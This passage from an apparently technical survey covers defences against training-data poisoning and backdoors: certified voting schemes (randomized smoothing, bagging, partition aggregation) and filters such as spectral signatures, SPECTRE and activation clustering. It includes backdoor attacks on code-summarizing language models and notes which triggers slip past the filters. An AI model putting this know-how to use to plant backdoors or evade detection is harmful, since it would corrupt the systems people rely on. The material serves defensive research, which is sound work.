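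Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, proposed this change of viewpoint and applied it to attackers who change only labels. In a problem with two classes, the defender flips each training label with probability q. Suppose the winning answer gets a share p of the vote over all such noisy label sets. An attacker who changed r labels cannot have altered the answer if

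r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / ( 2(1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q) ).

The denominator reflects how much changing one label shifts the distribution of noisy label sets. More noise makes the denominator smaller but also makes the vote less decisive.

The formula certifies flips only when the vote is extremely one-sided. With q = 0.1, a 99% share of the vote certifies no flips, and a 99.9999% share certifies three. Because of sampling error, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 trained models would certify only two flips.

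Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both the training and the sampling by using a linear classifier that they fit by least squares. With labels of 0 and 1, its output for a new image is

α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

where y₁ to yₙ are the training labels and the weights α depend only on the images. The classifier answers 1 if this sum is at least 1/2. Random label flips turn it into a sum of independent random terms, and a standard result, the Chernoff inequality, limits the probability that such a sum lands on the wrong side of 1/2. One matrix calculation and a short optimisation for each test image therefore replace thousands of training runs, and the certificate has no sampling error.

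This calculation can also establish vote shares that sampling cannot. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, the team used q = 0.0001. At that noise level, the formula certifies 23 flips only if the losing answer's share is below 10^−184. The classifier was correct and certified at 23 flips on 81.3% of test images. For an undefended network, 23 flips were enough to change the answer on more than 99% of test images.

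On a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips among 50,000 labels.

A linear classifier needs good features, and the defender must learn them without using labels that the attacker may have changed. The features for Dogfish came from a network trained on ImageNet without any dogs or fish. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their certificate also covers clean-label poisoning, since changing an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to changing the label. But the weights α depend on the images, so the proof as it stands covers only attacks that leave the images unchanged.

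### Noise on the training images

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise to the training images as a defence against backdoors. All the training images placed end to end form one long vector, and the Gaussian smoothing theorem applies to that vector unchanged. The certified radius R therefore limits the ℓ2 norm of the attacker's changes to all the images together. An attacker who adds the same trigger δ to r images makes a total change of √r · ‖δ‖, so the certificate holds if

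‖δ‖ < R/√r.

The defender makes N noisy copies of the training set, trains a network on each and takes a majority vote. Networks trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so the defender also adds noise to the test image. Each network has a fixed noise vector, generated from a hash of the network's file, so the noise is effectively part of the network. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding noise to the test image raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

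Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training data for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1% for ImageNette. They tested three triggers, each with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, and measured certified accuracy only on images where the backdoor had fooled an ordinary network, so the ordinary network necessarily scores 0%.

| Data set | Networks trained | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, RAB | Certified accuracy |
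|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 93% | 93% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59–61% | 57% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93–95% | 92% | 9–16% |

The loss of clean accuracy is small, but the certificate covers only small triggers. At the noise level used for CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.2), 1,000 unanimous votes give a certified radius of about 0.49. For a trigger of norm 0.1, this covers at most 24 poisoned images, however large the training set is. The 5 × 5 white block from the earlier patch example has a norm of 8.7, so even a single image with that block is outside the certificate.

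The certificate also does not cover changed labels. It guarantees the answer that the same training set would have produced without the trigger but with the attacker's labels. In the traffic-sign backdoor described earlier, the stop signs would therefore still be labelled as speed limits after the trigger was removed. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping needs a separate defence.

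Weber and colleagues also show that RAB can avoid repeated training for a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, by calculating the smoothed vote exactly. On a data set of emails described by word counts, clean accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%, and certified accuracy was 33% to 42%. On CIFAR-10 images, where comparing raw pixels works poorly, certified accuracy was below 2%.

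### Votes among random subsets

Bagging, an old technique, trains many models on random subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it tolerates a limited number of poisoned examples, whatever they look like. Bagging works as a defence because most small subsets contain no poisoned examples if the attacker has poisoned only a few.

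Suppose each model trains on k examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from a set of n. If the attacker modifies r examples, the share of subsets that contain at least one of them is

s = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k.

In the worst case, the attacker controls every model trained on such a subset. The winner's share of the vote can then fall by s and the runner-up's can rise by s, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2s. With 100 modified images among MNIST's 60,000 and k = 100, s is 15.4%, so the winner needs a lead of about 31 percentage points.

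Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models with these settings and reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned images. Clean accuracy must be at least as high. They used the same 1,000 models for every test image, and there is at most a 0.1% chance that sampling error makes any certificate in the test set too large.

Larger values of the subset size k give more accurate models but make each subset more likely to contain poison. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used k = 500 by default, at which even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies a prediction against only about 65 modified images. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet let them use k = 100 and raised certified accuracy considerably, but they had to assume that the pretrained network was clean.

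A defender who trusts part of the data can do better by giving that part to every model and drawing random subsets only from the rest, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) do in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Each model then has more data without more exposure to poison.

### Fixed partitions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaces random subsets with a fixed partition. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) assigns each training example to one of k groups using a hash, a number calculated from the example itself. For images, the hash can simply be the sum of the pixel values. The defender trains one model on each group and takes a majority vote.

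Because the hash depends on nothing but the example, adding or deleting one example leaves every other example in its group. The change therefore reaches one model and can alter one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which closes the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then after ρ changes the winner has at least n₁ − ρ votes and the runner-up at most n₂ + ρ. The winner cannot fall behind while

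ρ ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2.

Suppose 250 models classify a road sign, and 160 vote for "stop", 80 for "speed limit" and 10 for other signs. After 40 changes, the worst case is a tie at 120 votes each. DPA breaks ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the certificate is 40 if "stop" comes first and 39 if "speed limit" does. Modifying an image counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion, because the modified image may be assigned to a different group. The certificate of 40 therefore covers 20 modified images.

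The guarantee involves no sampling and has no chance of error, but training must be deterministic. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each group and fix the random seed, so the same group always produces the same model.

The reported median is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. GTSRB is a set of 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Data set | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified changes |
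|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting can make up for very weak models. On MNIST, models trained on 20 digits each were right half the time, but their vote was right 93% of the time. A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so training more models helps on easy tasks. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, however, splitting the data into smaller groups weakened the models so much that the certificates shrank.

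If an attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be split into groups. Levine and Feizi learn shared features from the unlabelled images and then train a small classifier on each group. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.0% and the median certificate was 392 label flips, compared with 175 for random label flipping.

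### What the certificates count

The numbers from these defences are in different units, so a larger one does not necessarily mean better protection.

| Defence | What the certificate counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label-flip smoothing | Labels changed | Any change to the images |
| RAB | ℓ2 norm of all image changes together | Changed labels, insertions and deletions |
| Bagging | Examples inserted, deleted or modified | – |
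| DPA | Examples inserted or deleted, with a modification counted as two | – |

Suppose an attacker puts a bright yellow square on 30 stop signs in the training set and labels them as speed limit signs. Label-flip smoothing covers the 30 changed labels but not the squares. RAB covers neither, because the squares are too large. The attack counts as 30 poisoned examples under bagging and 60 changes under DPA. If the attacker adds 30 new images instead of altering existing ones, it counts as only 30 changes under DPA.

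Bagging and DPA also work against backdoors, even though the attacker changes the test image as well as the training data. The models vote on the image with its trigger, and the certificate guarantees the answer that models trained on clean data would have given for the same image. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this protects the defender only if the trigger does not fool cleanly trained models (a trigger that does is an evasion attack).

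### Few changes and weak models

The certified changes are a tiny part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, DPA's best median certificate covers 9 insertions or deletions among 50,000 training images, or 0.018%. Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper mentions an attack that gets a chosen image misclassified 90% of the time by manipulating 1% of the training data, which would be 500 images in CIFAR-10.

With few models, DPA can certify predictions against very few changes to the training data. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tests DPA against an attack on malware detectors that exploits disagreements between the detectors and the antivirus software that labels their training data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time in one setting, and most combinations of detector and defence stayed close to the undefended rate. The DPA ensemble had five models, and even a unanimous vote of five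 certifies a prediction against only two changes, so the attack doesn't contradict the theorem.

DPA loses a lot of clean accuracy on harder tasks. It reaches 70.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for ordinary training of a large modern network, although part of that gap comes from the older network design in the experiment. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason to expect such a limit. It proposes that if learning a task takes n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Better certificates would then depend mainly on models that need less data, which fits the gains from pretraining and unlabelled images.

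Training takes more computation in RAB than in DPA, even with the same number of models. RAB trains every network on a full noisy copy of the data, so 1,000 networks take about 1,000 times the computation of one. In DPA, each example trains only one model, and the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one GPU. DPA is hard to use with large models because each needs far more data than one group contains, and the defender has to store all the models and run them on every input.

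### Tighter certificates

The medians above assume that the attacker can choose a different poisoned data set for each test image, but in reality the same poisoned data set applies to all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, therefore calculate how many predictions a single attack can change. They also replace bagging's random draws with a hash, which limits how many models each poisoned example can affect. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by using each example in several models, and obtains larger certificates for individual predictions.

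DPA's certificate assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker control of a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many label flips each model can resist. If changing any one vote took four flips, an attacker who had to change 20 votes would need 80 flips instead of 20. In the paper's experiments, ensembles with few partitions and robust models got stronger guarantees than ensembles with very many partitions. The exact calculation applies to sufficiently wide networks, and the paper leaves an equivalent for finite networks to future work.

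Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets with noise on the images, the labels and the test input. Their certificate sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples and on the size of the changes to each image, each label and the test input. In the MNIST example with 100 modified images, 85% of the subsets contain no poison. Ordinary bagging assumes the attacker controls the models trained on the other 15%. If the attacker changed each image only slightly, added noise makes those models behave much as they would have on clean data, so the attacker gains less from them. The framework gives the first certificates for such small changes under bagging and includes RAB and ordinary bagging as special cases, but it does not cover insertions or deletions.

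Other methods certify a single model without voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks the possible effects of poison through training and describes this as complementary to voting, so a defender might apply it to each model in an ensemble. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) writes training and prediction as one optimisation problem. A solver then either proves that no allowed poison changes the prediction or finds poison that does. This works for standard training procedures, but such problems generally become very hard to solve as models and data sets grow.

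*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies DPA to language models by treating each token choice as a classification over the vocabulary. Models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the next token, and the vote gap gives a certificate as before. The defender has to run every model to generate each token.

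## Spectral signatures: finding poisoned examples by an outlying direction

Voting defences tolerate poisoned examples without identifying them, but they require training many models. A filter tries to find and delete the poisoned examples so that the defender can train one model on nearly all the remaining data, but it gives no certificate. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed such a filter for backdoors in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, when they knew of no effective defence.

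Suppose an attacker adds 250 pictures of trucks to a training set, each with a brown pixel in the same place, and labels them "deer". To fit these labels, the network has to classify these trucks as deer, and only the pixel distinguishes them from correctly labelled trucks. Because the pixel determines the label, training strengthens its effect from layer to layer, even though it is a tiny part of the image. In the last layers, the representations of the poisoned images share a large component that those of genuine deer lack. This component spreads the "deer" class out along one direction, and that spread is the spectral signature.

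The filter depends on this amplification. When Tran and colleagues applied it directly to pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Simpler measurements on the representations did not work well either, because the clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially in length and in their projections onto a random direction.

The mathematics comes from robust statistics, the study of how to estimate quantities such as an average when some of the data are corrupt. Goldblum and colleagues trace the field to 1960, but efficient algorithms for data with thousands of dimensions are much more recent.

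### The algorithm

The attacker can alter the training data and may know the network's architecture and training procedure, but the defender trains the network.

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representation r(x) of every example with that label.
3. Subtract the average representation r̄ from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
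4. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the direction, with length 1, along which the class varies most.
5. Give each example the score τ = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)².
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. After doing this for every label, train a new network from random weights on the remaining data.

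The score is squared because the defender does not know which side of the average the poison lies on. The extra half in step 6 leaves room for clean examples that happen to score highly. Step 7 starts from random weights because the first network contains the backdoor.

### How far out the poison must lie

In this section, ε is the poison fraction within one class, not the perturbation budget. Let Δ be the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. Along any direction u of length 1, the variance of the mixed class is

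(1 − ε) · clean variance + ε · poison variance + ε(1 − ε) · (Δ · u)².

The last term is the signature, and it is largest along Δ. If it is large enough, the top singular vector v points roughly along Δ.

Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this. Suppose the variance of each group is at most σ² in every direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

there is a threshold such that less than a share ε of the clean examples lies further out than it along v, and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples lies closer in. They call two such groups spectrally separable. The condition does not explain the factor of 1.5 in step 6, since up to about 2ε of the class could lie beyond the threshold.

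Rarer poison has to lie further from the clean examples to meet the condition, because the signature term shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. The two averages must be 7.7σ apart at a poison fraction of 10%, 11σ at 5%, and 24σ at 1%. This favours an attacker who needs only a few poisoned examples.

Suppose a class has 95 clean points that lie around 0 along some direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and five poisoned points at 10. The average is 0.5, and the poisoned points raise the variance along this direction from 1 to about 5.7. If the class has a variance of about 1 in all other directions, v will point this way. Each poisoned point scores 9.5², or about 90, while even a clean point at −3 scores only about 12. Deleting the seven highest-scoring points removes all five poisoned points and two clean ones.

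If the five poisoned points sit at 1.5 instead, they add only about 0.1 to the variance, so slightly more variation in another direction would make v point elsewhere. Even if v points the right way, each poisoned point scores only about 2. If the clean points follow a bell curve, around 15 of them score higher, so the seven points the filter deletes are all clean.

The first case just misses the theorem's condition, which requires a distance of 11, although the groups are plainly separate. The condition is strict because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for data of any shape. For ε = 5%, the inequality guarantees only that at most 5% of examples lie more than 4.5σ from their average, whereas in a bell curve 5% lie beyond 2σ.

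Real representations can also separate without meeting the condition. Tran and colleagues report the shift in the class average and the top singular values for two attacks on CIFAR-10. Assuming 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, the distance between the averages works out to about 4σ for one attack and 5.6σ for the other, below the 8.1σ that the condition requires. The top singular value still rose by 35% and 85%. The theorem explains why the filter can work, but a defender cannot use it to certify that a particular training set is clean after filtering. A version for finite data replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires more examples as the number of activations grows. It may require far more than the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class.

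### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues attacked a residual network. They chose eight pairs of source and target classes and used a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger, with random colours and positions. For each attack, they added either 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean images of the target class. They then tested the network on 1,000 images with the trigger and counted how many it assigned to the target class.

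The table lists four of the eight attacks in their main results, chosen to show the range of outcomes. The last column gives the share of images with the trigger that a network trained on clean data misclassifies as the target class.

| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
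| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dog | 500 | 94.3% | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% throughout. The filter can work even if it misses some poisoned images, since the 57 that remained in the first attack were too few to plant the backdoor again. A second network design, VGG, gave similar results with 500 poisoned images.

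The filter missed the most poisoned examples where the network had learned the trigger least well. This fits the explanation of the signature, because a weakly learned trigger adds little to the representation. It also suggests that the filter may miss more poisoned examples when an attack is just strong enough to work.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) reran the filter with trucks labelled as deer and found that it caught a smaller share of the poisoned images when there were fewer of them. They used one of the original pixel triggers and the same network design. With 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 471, and attack success fell from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, it removed only 103, and attack success stayed at 88%. With 125, it removed none, and attack success rose from 63% to 83%. They attribute the rise to the filter removing clean images, but they trained only one network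 per data set, so some of it may be chance.

The rerun was also less successful on other pairs of classes. In nine further one-pixel attacks, the filter removed between 195 and 491 of the 500 poisoned images. In the original experiments, it had always removed at least 493 out of 500 on this type of network. Neither paper explains the difference, so the near-perfect results in the table are probably closer to the best case than the typical one.

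### Cost

The defence takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, because the defender trains two networks instead of one. The defender also runs the first network over the training set to collect representations and computes one decomposition per class, which is a small part of the total because the filter needs only the top singular vector. By comparison, RAB trains up to 1,000 networks. The finished network classifies images at its normal speed.

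Tuning the filter can take far more compute, because testing each setting means retraining the model and attacking it again. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, spent 1,260 GPU-hours on 252 combinations of settings and attacks.

### Settings the defender has to guess

In step 6, the defender must guess the number of poisoned examples. If the defender expects 250 in a class and the attacker has added 500, the filter deletes 375 examples, so at least 125 poisoned ones remain. In experiments by Hayase and colleagues, 125 were enough for an attack success rate of 63%.

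A high guess for the number of poisoned examples wastes clean data. The defender does not know which class the attacker has targeted, so the filter deletes examples from every class. With a guess of 250 per class on CIFAR-10, it deletes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 of the 50,000, even if none are poisoned. Even with perfect detection, a filter that deletes 1.5 times the poison fraction has to delete clean examples equal to at least half that fraction, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) notes.

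This barely affected average accuracy in the original experiments. However, the filter deletes the clean examples that are furthest from their class average along v, and these may be the unusual ones that a model most needs. If v separates day from night in a class of stop signs, the filter could delete most of the night photographs, and the damage might not show up in average accuracy.

The choice of layer matters too. Tran and colleagues found that many of the later layers worked, and they used the second-to-last residual block because it removed more poisoned images on average than the others. They could make this comparison because they knew which images were poisoned, so a defender who does not know this cannot choose a layer in the same way.

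Le and colleagues examined these choices for language models that write summaries of Python functions. The attacker inserts useless code or renames variables, and the backdoored model then gives a fixed summary saying that the function loads safely. People who apply the filter to code models usually score examples along the top ten singular vectors and delete a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the true poison fraction. Le and colleagues compared these settings with 28 other combinations of the number of vectors, the model that supplies the representations and the share deleted.

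They count the usual setting as suboptimal against six of nine attacks, although in one of the six both it and the best alternative reduced attack success to 0%. The difference was largest for an attack that inserted randomly generated dead code into 5% of the data, where attack success after filtering was 100% with the usual setting and 4% with the best one. When the same attack poisoned 10% of the data, attack success was still 99% with the best setting.

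No setting worked best everywhere. At a poison fraction of 1%, attack success averaged 11% when the filter used ten or more vectors and 98% when it used three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the differences were well within the experiment's uncertainty. The best source of representations also depended on the trigger. These best settings were chosen by measuring attack success afterwards, so they show what the filter could achieve rather than what a defender would get.

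Le and colleagues propose a rough way to tell high poison fractions from low ones. If the defender's test data come from the same contaminated source, a backdoored model will score suspiciously high on them, because the fixed summary is easy to predict. In their experiments, a standard score for summaries rose from 17.7 to about 26 when 10% of the data were poisoned. At 1% it stayed between 17 and 20, so the test cannot detect rare poison.

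Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicts protection after retraining. The rank correlation between the two was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining examples that were clean. Researchers can use both measures to compare filters, but a defender cannot use them to tune one because a defender does not know which examples are poisoned.

### Dependence on labels and separation

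The filter examines each label separately, and it works only if the variation within a class is small compared with the distance between clean and poisoned examples. Merging classes makes this condition harder to meet. Tran and colleagues tested the effect by combining cats and dogs into one class of pets and adding poisoned cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned image in eight runs, and attack success fell to 0.3% or less. When they instead labelled poisoned pets as cars, at most six poisoned images remained.

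Two classes of similar animals are an easy test for this method. A model that writes free text has no fixed classes, so the defender has to group the data in some other way or examine it all together. The method also assumes that poisoned examples are a minority within their label. If most of a class is poisoned, the average moves towards the poisoned examples and the clean ones become the outliers.

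Some attacks leave little separation between poisoned and clean examples. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), a clean-label attack, the filter found none of the poisoned images for most class pairs. It also failed to detect *WaNet* (2021), whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. In *Just Rotate it* (2022), where the trigger is a rotation, separation depended on the network's random starting weights.

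### SPECTRE: measuring against clean variation

Sometimes the poisoned points are well separated, but along a direction that the filter does not examine. In the earlier example, five poisoned points lie at distance 10, the clean points have a standard deviation of 1, and the mixed class has a variance of 5.7. Suppose the same images also vary in brightness, with a standard deviation of 5. The variance along brightness is then 25, so v points in that direction, where the poisoned points look ordinary. Hayase and colleagues found that this was common in real representations, and they designed SPECTRE to correct it.

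Whitening fixes this by rescaling the data so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, it shrinks the brightness variance from 25 to 1 and leaves the variance along the poison direction at 5.7, which is now the largest.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples, meaning their variance in every direction, but the defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Rescaling by the mixture's covariance would reduce the variances of 25 and 5.7 both to 1, leaving no top direction. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator developed earlier by Diakonikolas and colleagues. The estimator computes a covariance and looks for the pattern in the data whose variation most exceeds what a Gaussian distribution with that covariance would allow. It then discards the most extreme examples along that pattern and repeats the process until no such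 excess remains. The estimator has been proven accurate for Gaussian data, but a network's activations are not guaranteed to be Gaussian.

The estimator also needs far more examples than dimensions. A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 clean images and each representation has 4,096 activations, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto the k directions with the largest variance. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison. If k is too large, the projection keeps directions in which the clean data are far from Gaussian, and the estimate fails.

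After whitening, SPECTRE scores each example by

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ).

Here h̃ is the whitened representation, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and I is the identity matrix, which is the covariance that clean data should have. Tr(Q), the sum of Q's diagonal entries, only sets the scale. The score is a weighted sum of squared distances that gives a direction more weight the further its variance exceeds 1. Increasing α shifts the weighting from equal across all directions at α = 0 towards the direction of largest variance, which is the only one that counts as α grows without limit. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives that direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

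Using only the top direction can fail, and so can weighting all directions equally. When 500 images were poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, using only the top direction left 118 of them in the data, because the poison varied widely in many directions and the top direction was 36° away from the line between the two averages. When 62 images were poisoned with a more varied trigger, equal weights left 22. Setting α = 4 left 0 poisoned images in the first case and 5 in the second.

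SPECTRE also uses the score to choose k. It runs the filter for each candidate value, whitens all the data using the covariance of the examples it kept, and chooses the k that gives the highest average score. If the filter has found the poison, the deleted examples will lie far from the rest. In experiments, this method removed 98% of the poison on average and at least 87% in every case. A fixed k of 100 removed 87% on average but only 4% in its worst case. SPECTRE finds the target class in the same way, so it doesn't have to delete clean examples from every class. It chose the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

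Hayase and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. The first used a single pixel. In the second, they divided the poisoned images into groups with different pixels and used all the pixels together at test time, which spreads the signature over several directions. In the third, they added a faint wave pattern to whole images. The target class was deer, with 5,000 clean images.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by original filter | Attack success after it | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after it |
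|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 91.6% | 123 | 0.0% |

SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in the clean-label attacks that succeeded more than 10% of the time. In two of the three versions of these attacks, the original filter removed every poisoned image when there were 250, but at most one when there were 125 or fewer. In the third, it removed 47 of 250 and 28 of 125.

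Robust whitening accounts for much of the improvement. When 125 images carried the one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed none of them without whitening, 51 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and nearly all with whitening based on the robust estimate.

The defender still has to guess the poison fraction. A guess that is too low leaves poisoned examples in the data, but a moderately high one does little harm, since Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE is not very sensitive to the number of deletions once that number exceeds the number of poisoned examples. SPECTRE also takes more computation than the original filter because it repeats the robust estimate for each value of k and each class. Running all the defences in the paper took about 200 hours on single processor cores, plus about 100 GPU-hours for training.

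SPECTRE can also fail. When Hayase and colleagues tried other pairs of classes with the three-pixel trigger, it removed 374 of 500 poisoned aeroplanes from the truck class, and attack success remained at 58%. It found only one of 125 poisoned dogs in the cat class, and attack success after retraining was 67%, higher than the 53% without a defence. They suspect that the clean and poisoned representations had already merged before the layer that SPECTRE examines, so whitening could not separate them. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), an independent test on small synthetic training sets, SPECTRE detected the poison in some data sets but could not separate it on CIFAR-10.

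## Activation clustering: finding poisoned examples by splitting each class

Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and tests whether one of them is poisoned, whereas the spectral filter ranks the examples in a class and deletes as many as the defender specifies. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues designed activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) for an attacker who can add mislabelled examples with a trigger but cannot control training. They believed it was the first method to find such examples without any data known to be clean, although the spectral filter, from the same year, does not need clean data either.

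Suppose the "speed limit" class contains genuine speed-limit signs and some stop signs with a yellow square. The trained network gives both the same label, but it bases that label on speed-limit features in the genuine signs and on stop-sign features together with the square in the poisoned ones. If the last hidden layer reflects this difference, its activations for the class form two groups.

### The algorithm

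1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record its activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Group the activations by label.
4. Within each label, use independent component analysis (ICA) to reduce each example's activations to ten numbers.
5. Split each label's examples into two clusters with 2-means.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.
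7. Delete the poisoned examples and retrain, or give them their correct label and continue training.

The 2-means procedure starts with two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This favours splits in which examples lie close to their own centre.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions because distances become less informative when there are many. Six, ten and fourteen components gave about the same results. ICA worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance. Standard ICA software starts with PCA, rescales the directions it keeps to equal variance, and then rotates them to make the results as independent as possible. Rotation doesn't change distances, and 2-means uses only distances, so the advantage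 probably comes from the rescaling. Rescaling stops a large but harmless variation such as brightness from dominating the distances, as whitening does in SPECTRE.

### Three rules for judging a cluster

2-means returns two clusters for every class, whether or not the class contains poison, so detection depends on the rule in step 6.

The relative size rule relies on the tendency of clean classes to split into roughly equal halves, while a class with 15% poison splits into about 85% and 15%. The defender sets a limit, the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and flags any cluster below it. With a limit of 35%, the defender flags the smaller cluster if a class of 1,000 images splits into 850 and 150, but flags neither if it splits into 520 and 480.

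The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. For one example, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the example's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 10, the score is 0.8. If b is only 2.2, the score is 0.09, and the boundary between the clusters means little. The defender averages the score over the class and treats the smaller cluster as poisoned if the average is above a threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, or one based on trusted clean data if the defender has any.

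Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Let l be the number of examples that get their own label, and p the number that get the most common other label. The defender considers the cluster poisoned if l/p is below a threshold, which is 1 by default. Suppose the new network classifies 12 of the 150 suspect "speed limit" images as speed limits, 130 as stop signs and 8 as other signs. The ratio is 12/130, or about 0.09, so the defender considers the cluster poisoned. The new network was not trained on images that pair the yellow square with the wrong label, so it correctly classifies most of the suspect images as stop signs. The defender also learns which class the poisoned images came from.

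### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two image data sets and one text data set. In MNIST, they inverted a few pixels in one corner of some images of each digit and labelled those images as the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. They cut traffic signs out of LISA, a collection of video frames filmed from a moving car, sorted them into five classes, and poisoned the speed-limit class with the Post-it attack from *BadNets*. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and labelled them negative.

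Two further tests used a varied target class and took the poison from several classes. One merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class. The other targeted warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes.

| Target class | Source of the poison | Poison fraction | Accuracy | F1 score |
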